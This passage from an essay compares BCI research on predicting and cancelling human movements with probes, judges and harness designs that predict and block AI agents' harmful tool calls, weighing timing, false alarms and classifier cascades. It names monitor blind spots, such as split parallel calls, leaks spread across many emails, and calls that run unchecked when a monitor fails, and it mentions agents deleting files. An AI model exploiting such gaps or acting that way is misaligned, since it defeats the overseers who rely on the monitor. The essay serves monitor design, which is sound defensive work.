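To track the model's leaning through a response, the team cut the response off after each sentence and had the model complete it ten times. They measured the leaning at each point as the share of completions that showed the behaviour. The leaning could change for trivial reasons. In one example, the model was 70% likely to comply with a request if its reasoning opened with "Okay", but 40% likely if it opened with "Alright".

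Kortukov and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict these shares from the activations at the end of each sentence. In 64% to 91% of cases, the probes correctly identified whether the behaviour was more likely than not. For comparison, the team trained other probes only on activations from the final answers, where the behaviour had already happened. These probes did much worse than the first set early in the reasoning, though the gap narrowed towards the end. The team concluded that models have "prediction features", which track what is likely to come, and separate "detection features", which respond to behaviour already in the text.

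Training a pre-action monitor on transcripts of finished misbehaviour is convenient, but the resulting probe may recognize the misbehaviour only once it appears. The study does not show that the prediction features contain a hidden plan. It compared its probes with random guesses and the dataset's average, but not with a predictor that read the reasoning text. The accuracy figures are also pooled across many prompts, so part of a probe's accuracy could come from recognizing which prompts usually lead to the behaviour.

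### Thoughts with no intent to act

People often imagine words without meaning to say them. Designers of speech implants had some reason to think that the implants would not pick up these words. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* said it was likely that imagined speech largely bypasses the brain areas that control speaking.

Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, found by contrast that a word produced a similar pattern of activity in the motor cortex whether or not people tried to say it, though the pattern was usually weaker when they did not try. They recorded from electrodes in four people who could not speak intelligibly because of illness or a stroke. The participants tried to say seven short words, imagined saying them, heard them and read them silently. With a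 50-word vocabulary, a decoder trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on sentences that three of the participants had only imagined saying.

A decoder trained on imagined speech could read some inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, without instructions on how to count, the decoder produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted. For more open-ended thoughts, such as a favourite film quote, its output was mostly gibberish.

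If attempted and imagined words differ only in the strength of their signals, a decoder will struggle to tell a faint attempt from a vivid thought. Kunz and colleagues therefore looked for a separate signal of the intent to speak. Their first recordings used a separate block of trials for each kind of speech, so drift could have caused a difference in average activity. They repeated the experiment with attempted and imagined words in random order, and a clear difference remained. When they removed this "motor-intent" signal from the data, a classifier identified the words about as well as before but confused attempted words with imagined ones more often. The signal for intent is therefore at least partly separate from the signal for the word itself.

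The team tested two safeguards. For implants that decode attempted speech, they added imagined sentences, labelled as silence, to the training data. The decoder then largely ignored imagined speech and decoded attempted speech as well as before, but they tested this only on stored recordings. For implants that decode imagined speech, they made the system ignore everything until the user imagined a particular keyword. In live tests with one participant, it detected the keyword with 98.75% accuracy.

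Language models can also describe an action without taking it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, the researchers told models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. Two Llama models wrote that they were going to call a tool but almost never produced a valid call. The smaller one's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. A monitor that relied on what the models wrote would have predicted calls they didn't make.

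A monitor for destructive commands must similarly handle an agent that considers deleting a file and rejects the idea. As with the speech decoder, its builders could add many examples of this to the training data and label them harmless. An unlock phrase would work less well for agents, because an implant user wants the device to decode the right words, whereas an agent that intends harm has no reason to announce its intent.

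### States that make an action likely

A decoder may correctly detect that a situation calls for an action that the agent then doesn't take. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured how often this happens. They asked four models arithmetic and factual questions, each ten times, without tools. If a model got a question wrong even once, they counted that question as needing a tool for that model. They then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model used it.

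The models either made an unnecessary call or missed a necessary one on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The main type of error varied by model. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls on 38.2% of the problems and missed necessary ones on only 3.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B missed necessary calls on 39.0%.

The researchers trained one linear probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Both often worked, although need was harder to predict for factual questions. The two probes' weight vectors pointed in partly similar directions in some middle layers, but they were nearly perpendicular at the last token of the question in the late layers, which determine the first output token. When a model called a tool it didn't need, or didn't call one it needed, the need probe had usually predicted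 the need correctly, often with high confidence.

Two probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated scores if certain activations tend to rise and fall together, so perpendicular directions do not prove that the two signals are unrelated. The disagreement between need and behaviour is stronger evidence that they differ, because it does not depend on the angle between the probes. Cheng and colleagues also used the need probe to force or block calls on new questions, which cut Qwen3-8B's mismatch on arithmetic from 41.6% to 9.4%.

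A prompt can also make a tool call likely by default. Gong and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B had an 85% average chance of starting with a tool call when the request was neutral. Most of this default came from the part of the prompt that shows the model how to format a call. Verbs such as "write" in the request largely left the default in place, but verbs such as "discuss" reduced the chance to 0.4%. A high score on a probe for tool calls may therefore mean only that the request contained nothing to suppress the default.

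*Goal-Drift Probes* reports a very accurate prediction that is probably of this kind. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Linear probes predicted three steps ahead whether it would fail, with an AUROC of 0.989.

Failing attempts may run longer than successful ones, so a probe could do well by detecting the step number. The researchers removed all the information about step number that a linear probe could use, and the AUROC stayed at 0.939 or above at every layer. Nonlinear information about the step number could have remained, but a linear probe would have difficulty using it. The AUROC averaged 0.99 on task types left out of the probe's training data, and fell to between 0.88 and 0.91 on new sets of runs. Probes for a Llama model reached 0.97 to 0.98.

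These controls make a simple confound less likely, but they do not show that the signal reflects a decision. An agent can fail because it loses track of its goal, without deciding to fail. The directions for different kinds of failure were also very similar, which suggests that they reflect a general sign of trouble. A supervisor could use such a sign to decide when to step in, but not which command to block.

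### Separating a decision from its surroundings

Matched comparisons, such as Sarfati's pairs of commands and the one-verb pairs that Gong and colleagues built, remove the most obvious clues. But changing even one word changes the situation, and a probe trained on such pairs could simply detect the verb. Tests on new tasks help to rule this out. The vector that Gong and colleagues derived from coding requests also controlled calls for web searches, database queries and emails, where the verbs were different. In each of these three areas, once they had adjusted the vector's length, adding it produced a call in all 100 test cases and subtracting it prevented one in all 100.

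They also tried requests with no instruction, such as a user mentioning a task they had not yet done. Subtracting the vector stopped 93.1% of the calls the model would otherwise have made. Subtracting it at 1.5 times the strength stopped all of them, while a random vector of the same length stopped 16.2%.

Such interventions can show that a signal influences the action. To find where this influence lies, Gong and colleagues copied activations from a "write" run into the matching "discuss" run, one layer and one token at a time. In the early layers, only copying at the verb produced a call. By layer 24, copying the activations at the last token of the prompt produced a call every time. This is the strongest evidence so far that a readable signal is part of how a model chooses to act, but it concerns only whether a call begins, not what the call will do.

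A monitor can work without a causal signal, just as a barometer can forecast rain without causing it. But a signal that only accompanies the action may stop accompanying it when the prompt, tools or model change. A forecast can also be useful for control without proof that the features behind it cause the behaviour. Kortukov and colleagues had a model write several versions of each sentence and kept the one their probe scored lowest or highest. Depending on which they kept, one model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.2% to 29.0% or rose to 89.5%. The method selects text and never edits activations, so the result shows that the forecasts are informative but not that the features cause the behaviour.

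The hardest cases for a monitor are when the agent changes its mind. If the score falls when the agent drops a plan, the probe is at least tracking what the agent is inclined to do, but if it stays high, the probe is detecting the situation or the thought of the plan. In people, researchers have to wait for such reversals or provoke them, for instance with a game in which players prepare a movement and must cancel it if a signal appears.

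Studying people's intentions can also change them. When Verbaarschot and colleagues asked volunteers to report on their intentions, the readiness potential became smaller. When they played sounds at random moments, people acted about 300 milliseconds sooner. Researchers can alter brain activity too, but only crudely. In one experiment that Lavazza describes, researchers applied a magnetic pulse to a motor area 200 milliseconds after people moved, which made them report an earlier time for their intention to move.

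Language models avoid much of this difficulty because anyone with access to the model can save its state, continue from it many times and discard the copies. At 12 points in coding sessions of up to 9,643 steps, *ContextEcho* (2026) copied the session and questioned the copy, leaving the original untouched. To repeat an agent's actions, the harness must also restore the agent's files. It cannot restore an outside website or recall a sent email, so these reruns should be done in a sandbox.

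Researchers could hold the situation fixed by having the agent reason and act many times from the same prompt, then comparing those runs. A probe that detects only the request would give every run the same score. If the probe gave higher scores to the runs that end in a deletion, it would have to be using something that arose during the run. That could still be the agent's own words, so the comparison would also need a monitor that reads the reasoning. Researchers could then stop each run at the point where the probe reads the activations and continue it a hundred times from there. If 70 of the continuations delete the file, the agent is leaning towards deletion but has not committed to it, and a well-calibrated probe should give a probability of about 0.7.

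## Can a predicted action be stopped in time?

A correct prediction prevents harm only if something can still stop the action. The last chance to stop a simple human movement comes roughly a fifth of a second before the muscle becomes active. An AI agent's harness can delay running a finished tool call for as long as its operator wants, which removes the deadline for many actions but not all.

### A duel with a brain-computer interface

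*Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (Schultze-Kraft, 2016) describes a game in which people tried to move before a BCI could stop them. Each player sat at a screen with one foot near a pedal. When a circle turned green, the player had to wait two seconds and could then press the pedal at any time. If the circle turned red first, the player had to keep still. Players earned a bonus for pressing before the circle turned red, and for waiting longer to press.

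In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The researchers used the recordings from this stage to train a linear classifier for each player to distinguish the 1.2 seconds of brain activity before a movement from the 1.2 seconds before the green light. In the second stage, the classifier scored the latest 1.2 seconds of activity every 10 milliseconds, and the light turned red when the score crossed a threshold. The players did not know about this change. Before the third stage, the researchers told the players that they were using a computer to predict when the players would move, and asked them to be unpredictable.

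Two of the 12 players left after the first stage because their readiness potentials were so weak that the classifier did little better than guessing. In trials where the light could turn red, the other ten produced these outcomes:

| Outcome | Random red lights | BCI, players unaware | BCI, players told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed before any red light | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed despite a red light | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
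| Began to move after a red light but did not press | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Did not move after a red light | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

In 35% to 39% of the trials with the BCI (the middle two rows), the red light came too late to stop the movement from starting. When players pressed despite a red light, it had usually come after the leg muscle became active. When they began to move but did not press, it had come somewhat earlier. In either case, it had hardly ever come more than about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, so Schultze-Kraft put the point of no return for starting the movement at that time. The point of no return for completing the press came later, after the movement had begun.

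A player who kept still after an early red light may not have been about to move, so the team made two checks. In 40% of the trials in the later stages, the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green, and the player eventually pressed. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement, so the BCI could detect some movements early enough for players to cancel them. The team also looked for a drop in certain brain rhythms, a sign of preparation that has a different source from the readiness potential. A classifier for this drop was 58.9% accurate just before red lights with no movement after them, compared with 50.5% before random red lights and about 65% in trials with a movement. Some players had therefore cancelled a real movement, but many of the other red lights could have been false alarms.

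Nerve signals take only about 25 to 30 milliseconds to travel from the brain to the calf. Schultze-Kraft attributes the 200-millisecond limit mainly to the time a player needs to notice the red light and cancel the movement. The point of no return therefore depends on the stopping method as well as the action. If the computer had disconnected the pedal instead of showing a light, it could have blocked the press at any time before the pedal made contact.

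### Differences between people

Matsuhashi and Hallett had already estimated the point of no return without a BCI. They played tones at random moments while people made spontaneous movements, and told them to cancel if they were intending to move when a tone sounded. People ignored tones that came before they intended to move, and moved later. When a tone came while they were preparing to move, they cancelled, so few movements followed these tones. When a tone came too late to cancel, they moved anyway. The point of no return is the time before a movement at which movements start to follow tones again. Verbaarschot and colleagues give this estimate as about 130 milliseconds.

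*Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2016) used a version of this method with 12 people, who pressed a button whenever they wanted to see the next picture. The average point of no return was 252 milliseconds before the press, and individual estimates ranged from 80 to 670 milliseconds. The median was lower, at about 200 milliseconds, because two people with early points of no return raised the average.

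Some of this spread may be measurement error. Half of the participants found it hard to judge whether they had been intending to press when the tone sounded, and three said the tone itself sometimes made them feel an intention. Still, a warning timed for the average person would probably come too late for some. Blankertz and colleagues also expect the limit to vary from one movement to the next, and warn that it may be impossible to tell in a single case whether it has passed.

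### Stopping as a race

In 1984, Logan and Cowan proposed that stopping is a race between a process that leads to the action and another, triggered by a stop signal, that leads to its cancellation. Whichever finishes first determines what the person does. *Biophysical modeling of frontocentral ERP generation links circuit-level mechanisms of action-stopping* explains that, in this model, whether stopping succeeds depends on the timing of the stop process, not its strength.

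A successful stop produces no response that researchers can time, so they have to infer how long stopping takes. Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, recommend a task in which people respond quickly to arrows, and a stop signal follows the arrow on a quarter of the trials. The delay before the signal grows after each successful stop and shrinks after each failure, until the person stops about half the time. Suppose someone's median response time is 500 milliseconds, and they stop half the time when the signal comes 300 milliseconds after the arrow. Stopping must finish about 500 milliseconds after the arrow, so it takes about 200 milliseconds.

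The same reasoning gives a condition for any pre-action monitor:

R + D + H < E

R is when the monitor reads the warning signal, and E is when the effect becomes irreversible, both measured from the same starting point. D is how long the monitor takes to decide, and H is how long it takes to halt the action.

In the duel, D was very short and H was about 200 milliseconds. To prevent any movement, the BCI had to detect the coming movement at least 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. It had longer to prevent only the press, because players took about 300 milliseconds to complete the movement. On average, a red light could therefore still prevent the press until about 100 milliseconds after the muscle became active. This fits the recordings, in which players gradually aborted fewer presses and completed more as the red light came later.

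All four quantities vary, so a monitor that meets the condition on average may still fail often. *Stopping eyes and hands* notes that the time a person needs to stop probably varies, and presents evidence that the processes of acting and stopping can interfere with each other. Similarly, heavy computation by an agent might slow down a monitor that runs on the same processor. The stop process may also fail to start. Verbruggen and colleagues report that people sometimes respond even when the stop signal appears at the same time as the signal to act, which leaves plenty of time to stop.

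### Earlier warnings are less accurate

An earlier reading makes R smaller but is usually less reliable. Verbaarschot and colleagues (2016) trained a separate classifier for each of many half-second windows in the 2.5 seconds before a button press. Each classifier had to distinguish its window from a quiet period about three seconds before the press. Classifiers using the readiness potential did no better than chance on windows about 1.5 seconds or more before the press. Even the classifiers that beat chance had an average accuracy of only 54% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

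In the duel, the threshold controlled the same trade-off. A lower threshold would have turned the light red sooner, but also more often when the player was not preparing to move. The team treated predictions more than a second before a movement as likely false alarms, and chose the threshold that put the most predictions in the final second. With that threshold, most of the silent predictions came around the start of the movement, too late for the player to keep it from starting. The classifier's score at that moment also tended to be higher for faster presses (r = −0.22), so higher scores tended to leave slightly less time to stop.

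Predicting an action a fraction of a second earlier can still be useful, as the emergency-braking study by Haufe and colleagues illustrates. At 100 km/h, a car covers the study's 20-metre gap in 0.72 seconds. A driver can easily take about a second to start slowing the car effectively, even though the decision to brake came several hundred milliseconds before that. Blankertz and colleagues report that brain and muscle signals made detection more accurate from about 200 to 1,000 milliseconds after the car ahead showed its brake lights. The team found the same result when 20 people drove a real car on a test track. Part of the signal was the brain's response to the brake lights, so the classifier was partly detecting the situation, but this isn't a problem when the situation calls for braking.

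A car could use the warning to brake by itself or to tighten the seat belts. Tightening the belts does little harm if the warning is wrong, but braking is riskier because the driver might have been about to swerve instead. Blankertz and colleagues advise against using such predictions to trigger critical actions, since acting sooner leaves the person less time to reconsider. This concern does not apply to a monitor that only blocks actions.

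### The point of no return for a tool call

A language model may settle on a command while it reads the prompt, while it reasons or while it writes the command, but the command has no effect until the harness runs it. An operator can program the harness to hold every call until the monitor approves or blocks it. The operator then controls E and can always make it late enough for the monitor to finish. The equivalent in the duel would be a pedal that worked only after the computer had approved the press.

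The harness can also stop an action without the model's cooperation. As Lavazza points out, players in the duel intended both to press the pedal and to hold back if the light turned red. The experiment therefore measured how late willing people could stop. But a secure harness can block a command to delete a file even if the model keeps trying to run it.

All this depends on the harness actually waiting. If it runs each call at once while the monitor works alongside, the race is back. Suppose that a command is 50 tokens long and the model writes 100 tokens a second. Ignoring the fixed parts of the call, the command is complete half a second after the token that opens it. A probe's score is only a weighted sum of a few thousand numbers, so assume that it takes 1 millisecond. Assume also that a language model acting as a judge takes 2 seconds, and that the harness needs 10 milliseconds to cancel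 a call. Counting from the opening token, the monitors compare as follows:

| Monitor | Starts | Can cancel by | If the harness does not wait | Delay to a harmless call if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the opening token | 0 s | 0.011 s | 0.489 s to spare | None |
| Judge that reads the reasoning | 0 s | 2.01 s | 1.51 s too late | 1.5 s |
| Judge that reads the finished command | 0.5 s | 2.51 s | 2.01 s too late | 2 s |

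All three monitors can stop the command if the harness waits for their results, but only the probe is fast enough to stop it otherwise. When the harness does wait, the main benefit of reading the activations early is speed. A builder could instead run the probe at the last token of the command, which would add only about a millisecond of delay and give the probe more information because the command would be complete.

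A probe can also reduce the delay from a slower judge by selecting which calls the judge checks. In an episode of 40 harmless calls, a judge that checked every finished command would add 80 seconds. Sarfati's probe flagged 1.7% of the harmless commands from read-only tasks. At that rate, a judge that checked only flagged calls would add an average of about 1.4 seconds per episode. However, it would not check the overwrites that the probe missed, which were 6.2% of the overwrites in Sarfati's test.

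### Actions that the harness cannot simply hold

Withholding the next software command does not make a moving machine safe. A car at 100 km/h travels about 56 metres while a judge takes two seconds to decide, and then needs more distance to stop. For robots that cannot pause safely, physics determines E, so a monitor has to reach a verdict while the machine keeps moving.

Text or speech streamed to a person also has a deadline. At 100 tokens a second, a new token goes out every 10 milliseconds. The operator could hold back the latest 200 tokens, just long enough for a judge that takes two seconds, but the person would then wait two seconds for the first word. Without a buffer, the monitor must predict what the model will say next. This may gain little time, since Sarfati's predictions of overwrites were already much weaker 16 tokens earlier, which is only 160 milliseconds at this speed.

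Some methods for making agents faster leave less time to stop an action. Bai and colleagues predicted an agent's tool calls so that slow tools could start before the agent had finished writing. If such a tool sends a message or changes a file, it may do so before there is a finished call to hold. An operator can avoid this by starting tools early only if they have no lasting effects.

A monitor that scores parallel calls separately might miss harm that comes from combining them. Suppose an agent requests two calls at once, one to copy customer records into a folder and the other to make that folder public. The monitor might approve both. To catch the combination, the harness would have to hold both calls while the monitor scored them together. The slowest verdict would then delay every call in the batch.

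A long-running command may pass its point of no return gradually. If the harness halts a program that is halfway through deleting 10,000 files, it saves only the remaining 5,000. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* found that people could also interrupt a partly started movement, until their force on a sensor fell below a certain level.

Harm can also build up over calls that look harmless individually. An agent might leak a confidential document in 20 short excerpts, each in a separate email, and half of the document may have leaked by the time the pattern is clear. The monitor would have to combine evidence from many calls and detect the leak before too much had been sent. The scripts that Sarfati's agent saved and ran several turns later are an easier case, because the harness can still hold the call that runs the script if the monitor detects the danger by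 then.

Even when the harness can hold a call, the delay can cause problems. A price may move before an agent's trade goes through, or a colleague may edit the file that a held command was about to change. Operators may therefore want to set a time limit after which the harness runs the call without a verdict. The monitor would then have a deadline again, and if it crashed or fell behind, the call would run unchecked, just as an action goes ahead when the stop process never starts. The harness could instead block any call that has no verdict, but then the agent could do no work whenever the monitor was down.

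## How often would the monitor stop harmless actions?

Nearly everything an agent does is harmless, so false alarms matter even if each action has only a small chance of causing one. BCI researchers faced this problem when they tried to let people use a device at any time. Many BCIs read brain activity only in time slots that the system sets, but a self-paced BCI reads it continuously and has to stay inactive until the user wants to use the device.

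### Staying silent when the user intends nothing

The user of a self-paced BCI may be daydreaming or thinking about lunch between commands. Bashashati, Ward and Birch (2007) call this the no-control state in *Towards Development of a 3-State Self-Paced Brain-Computer Interface*. *Asynchronous non-invasive high-speed BCI speller with robust non-control state detection* points out that a BCI speller that cannot recognize this state will produce random output whenever the user pauses to think.

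Mason and Birch (2000), in *A Brain-Controlled Switch for Asynchronous Control Applications*, described an early self-paced switch designed to detect slow changes in scalp voltage related to imagined movements. In later tests reported by Bashashati and colleagues, the switch detected 41% of movements at a false-positive rate of 1%. But that rate is per decision, and the latest version made 16 decisions a second, or 960 a minute. It would therefore fire falsely about 9.6 times in a minute without commands. Consecutive errors might merge into one activation, but Bashashati and colleagues still considered 1% too high for most practical uses.

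The catch rate can't be compared directly with the 1%, because the catch rate is a share of movements and the 1% is a share of decisions. When Bashashati and colleagues tested their new designs, they counted a movement as detected if the system fired at least once in a 0.75-second window around it. That window holds 12 decisions, so a detector that fired at random on 1% of decisions would still catch about 11% of movements. The better design caught 58.1%, which is far above chance.

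Errors per decision are even harder to interpret when consecutive decisions use overlapping data. In *Detection of self-paced reaching movement intention from EEG signals*, Lew, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2012) looked for the readiness potential before people reached for a target at a time of their choosing. Every 10 milliseconds, their classifier scored the latest half-second of brain activity. In eight healthy volunteers, the detection rate peaked at an average of 76%, shortly before the hand moved. In a second experiment, with two healthy people and two stroke patients, the classifier wrongly detected an intention about 10% of the time for both healthy people and one patient. It did no better than chance for the other patient.

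At 100 decisions a second, a 10% rate means ten false detections a second. But successive half-second windows share almost all their data, so the errors probably come in runs. The same 10% could mean one six-second false alarm a minute or twelve half-second ones, which a user would experience very differently.

A count of false alarms per minute avoids this ambiguity. Candrea, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch scan spelling*, tested an implant in a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. He had 128 electrodes on the surface of his brain and tried to close his right hand to produce a click. A spelling program highlighted rows and letters in turn, and he clicked to select one. The decoder classified his brain activity as rest or grasp every 100 milliseconds, and the system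 clicked when enough of the last seven results were "grasp". The researchers tried two rules:

| Median result | All 7 must be "grasp" | At least 4 of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted clicks detected | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| False clicks per minute | 0.029 | 0.101 |
| Delay from movement to detection | 0.75 s | 0.48 s |
| Correct characters per minute | 9.1 | 10.2 |

The looser rule produced about one false click every ten minutes, or one per 6,000 decisions. The difference in false clicks between the two rules could be due to chance. The participant made more than 11 intended clicks a minute, so over 99% of all clicks were real. But the researchers counted errors only while he was spelling. If the decoder had the same error rate while he rested, it would produce about six false clicks an hour and no real ones. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, suggests measuring the cumulative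 risk of errors over hours or days of use.

Researchers also cannot directly observe what a BCI user intends. According to *Self-Paced (Asynchronous) BCI Control of a Wheelchair in Virtual Environments*, they must either tell the user when to act or have the user report whether each action was correct. False alarms are easier to count with an agent, because the harness can record what each command did.

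### False alarms over an agent's episode

Sarfati's probe makes one decision per tool call, so its false alarms accumulate much more slowly than those of a BCI that decides many times a second. The agent averaged 21 calls per episode in the 100 read-only episodes. At a false-positive rate of 1.7%, the expected number of false alarms per episode is 21 × 0.017 = 0.36. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.983²¹, or 30%.

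The 1.7% rate is based on only 10 flagged calls, and Sarfati's uncertainty interval runs from 0.9% to 3.0%. Over 21 calls, that range gives a 17% to 47% chance of at least one false alarm. The rate could be higher in a new project, since nearly all these calls came from projects in the probe's training data. False alarms may also cluster, for example when an agent retries a command that triggered one. The average would still be 0.36 false alarms per episode, but fewer episodes would contain one.

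Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on how common harmful calls are. If r is the share of calls that are harmful, c is the catch rate and f is the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

With c = 93.8% and f = 1.7%, the monitor would produce these alarms per 100,000 calls:

| Harmful calls | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
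|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 938 | 1,683 | about 1 in 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94 | 1,698 | about 1 in 19 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,700 | about 1 in 180 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1,700 | about 1 in 1,800 |

The number of false alarms barely changes between rows because nearly all calls are harmless in each. The rates of harm are only examples, and the calculation assumes that the probe would catch forbidden overwrites as often as it caught permitted ones in the study.

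If one call in 10,000 is harmful, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009% for half the alarms to be real. A test on 600 harmless calls is too small to establish a rate that low. Even if the probe had flagged none of them, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would require about 30,000 harmless calls with no false alarms. The agent made only 15,347 calls across the study's two sets of episodes.

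An alarm can also be correct but unnecessary. In the second set, the agent made about 2.7 permitted overwrites per bug-fixing episode. A monitor that halted every predicted overwrite would interrupt most of this work. The operator therefore needs to combine the prediction with a rule about what the agent may do in the current task.

### A high AUROC with frequent warnings

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) describes a probe that had an excellent AUROC but still raised several warnings per episode. The probe monitored OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In a simulator, OpenVLA attempted each of five tasks 20 times under each of two conditions. It succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with normal images, and in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

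The researchers trained a linear probe to recognize the steps just before a failure. In failed episodes with the rectangle, it distinguished those steps from others with an AUROC of 0.972. They then set a warning threshold, and the probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode with normal images.

AUROC depends only on how the scores of positive and negative cases compare. If an episode had twice as many harmless steps with the same spread of scores, the AUROC would be the same, but there would be about twice as many false alarms. Mahato and Ren also guaranteed some warnings by setting the threshold at the level that 5% of steps in the clean episodes exceeded. Judging by their figures, an episode lasted about 380 steps, so about 19 steps per episode were above the threshold. The monitor issued a warning only after two such steps in a row, then paused before it could issue another, which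 reduced the count to 3.32 warnings per episode.

AUPRC is a better measure for rare events. It averages the share of flagged cases that are real as the threshold falls and the monitor catches more real cases. Random guessing would give an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases in the data. The probe's AUPRC was 0.352, which is far above chance but means most flagged steps would be false alarms across much of the threshold range.

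Some of the 3.32 warnings may have been correct, because "clean" describes only the images, and the model failed 43 of the 100 clean episodes even without a monitor. The count does not separate warnings that preceded a failure from the others.

Mahato and Ren also acknowledge several limits. The training and test episodes shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the AUROC may be lower on new episodes. They counted warnings in the same episodes they used to set the threshold. Automatic rules determined when each failure began, and nobody checked these times by hand. When they shifted the images instead of covering part of them, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

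### Higher thresholds and repeated detections

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but this can sharply lower the catch rate. According to Bashashati and colleagues, the brain switch detected almost every movement at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 41% of movements at 1%. *Brain interface research for asynchronous control applications* (Borisoff, Mason and Birch, 2006) reported 73% detection at a false-positive rate of 2%. These figures may come from different versions and tests, but they suggest how steep the trade-off can be.

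The monitor could also require several detections before acting, as the click decoder does. This removes isolated errors but adds delay. At one decision every 100 milliseconds, four detections take at least 0.4 seconds and seven take at least 0.7. Requiring several detections also works poorly when errors tend to occur in consecutive steps. If errors in the robot study had been independent, two consecutive steps would both have exceeded the threshold by chance only 0.25% of the time, or about once per episode, but the monitor raised more than three times as many warnings.

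A monitor that reads a model's text as it streams can smooth its scores similarly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic built to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. During training, Anthropic averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not make a whole conversation look harmful. It also gave more weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, which heavily penalized confident false alarms. With the threshold set to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, the probe missed fewer stored attacks with both changes than with either alone.

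Repeated detection is harder to apply to a tool call. Sarfati's probe produces only one score per call, and earlier tokens carry a weaker signal. The monitor could wait for two suspicious calls before it halts the agent, but then the first call would run.

### A cheap probe with a second check

A false alarm does less damage if it only triggers a closer look. A cascade, in which a probe that uses little compute selects cases for a slower classifier, therefore limits the damage from false alarms as well as saving time. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that more false positives are acceptable at the first stage because the system does not refuse a request on the probe's score alone.

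Cunningham and colleagues ran such a cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier based on a smaller Claude model. The system then combined both scores and flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, clearing about 99% of those the probe had sent to the classifier. The 0.05% includes any real attacks, so the share of harmless requests flagged may be slightly lower.

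The probe did not reduce refusals compared with the team's previous cascade, which used a small language model as its first stage and refused only 0.036% of requests. Its main benefit was to cut computation to about an eighth. The new cascade also seemed harder to defeat. In about 198,000 attempts to get past it, testers found one serious weakness, a lower rate than for the previous cascade. This may be partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. A second check removes few errors if it is wrong in the same cases as the first.

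Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, had a harder time with false alarms in very long prompts. Their probes at Google DeepMind look for users who want help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that contained whole code repositories, many of them close to a million tokens long. The results depended heavily on how a probe combined its scores for individual tokens:

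| How the probe combines token scores | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Sum of several single-token maximums | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Averaging the scores over the whole prompt dilutes a short harmful request until it has almost no effect. Taking the highest score avoids this, but every extra harmless token is another chance for a high score, just as every extra decision is another chance for a BCI to trigger by mistake. A larger version of the probe in the third row flagged 82.14% of the harmless prompts. The team chose the probe in the last row for further tests. Training another probe on long prompts also worked well, but raised the training cost 22-fold.

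Agents can also build up long histories. Sarfati's probe reads a single token, so it has no token scores to combine, but it was tested only in episodes of up to 40 calls. Its false-positive rate could differ in much longer sessions.

In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe decided the clear cases and passed those with intermediate scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model. When it passed on about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than the chosen probe on short, harmless questions about cybersecurity, raising false alarms 14.09% of the time, compared with 6.71% for the probe.

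Both companies' systems screen for misuse by users rather than predict an agent's next action. A harmful request is already in the text, and its meaning may be spread over many tokens. An agent, however, may choose a harmful command during an ordinary task, and a pre-action monitor has only a brief moment to detect it. The results show that cascades can work at scale, but their error rates do not apply to predicting agents' actions.

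A cascade could still help an agent's monitor a great deal. Suppose one call in 10,000 is harmful, and Sarfati's probe passes every call it flags to a judge that confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. In 100,000 calls, the judge would cut the false alarms from 1,700 to 85, and about one remaining alarm in 11 would be real, instead of one in 180. But the judge would also wrongly clear some harmful calls, lowering the overall catch rate from 93.8% to 84%.

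### Setting the threshold by cost

The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed action is than a needless halt. Let M be the cost of a missed harmful action, N the cost of a needless halt and p the probability that a call is harmful. Letting the call run costs pM on average, and halting it costs (1 − p)N. Halting is therefore cheaper when

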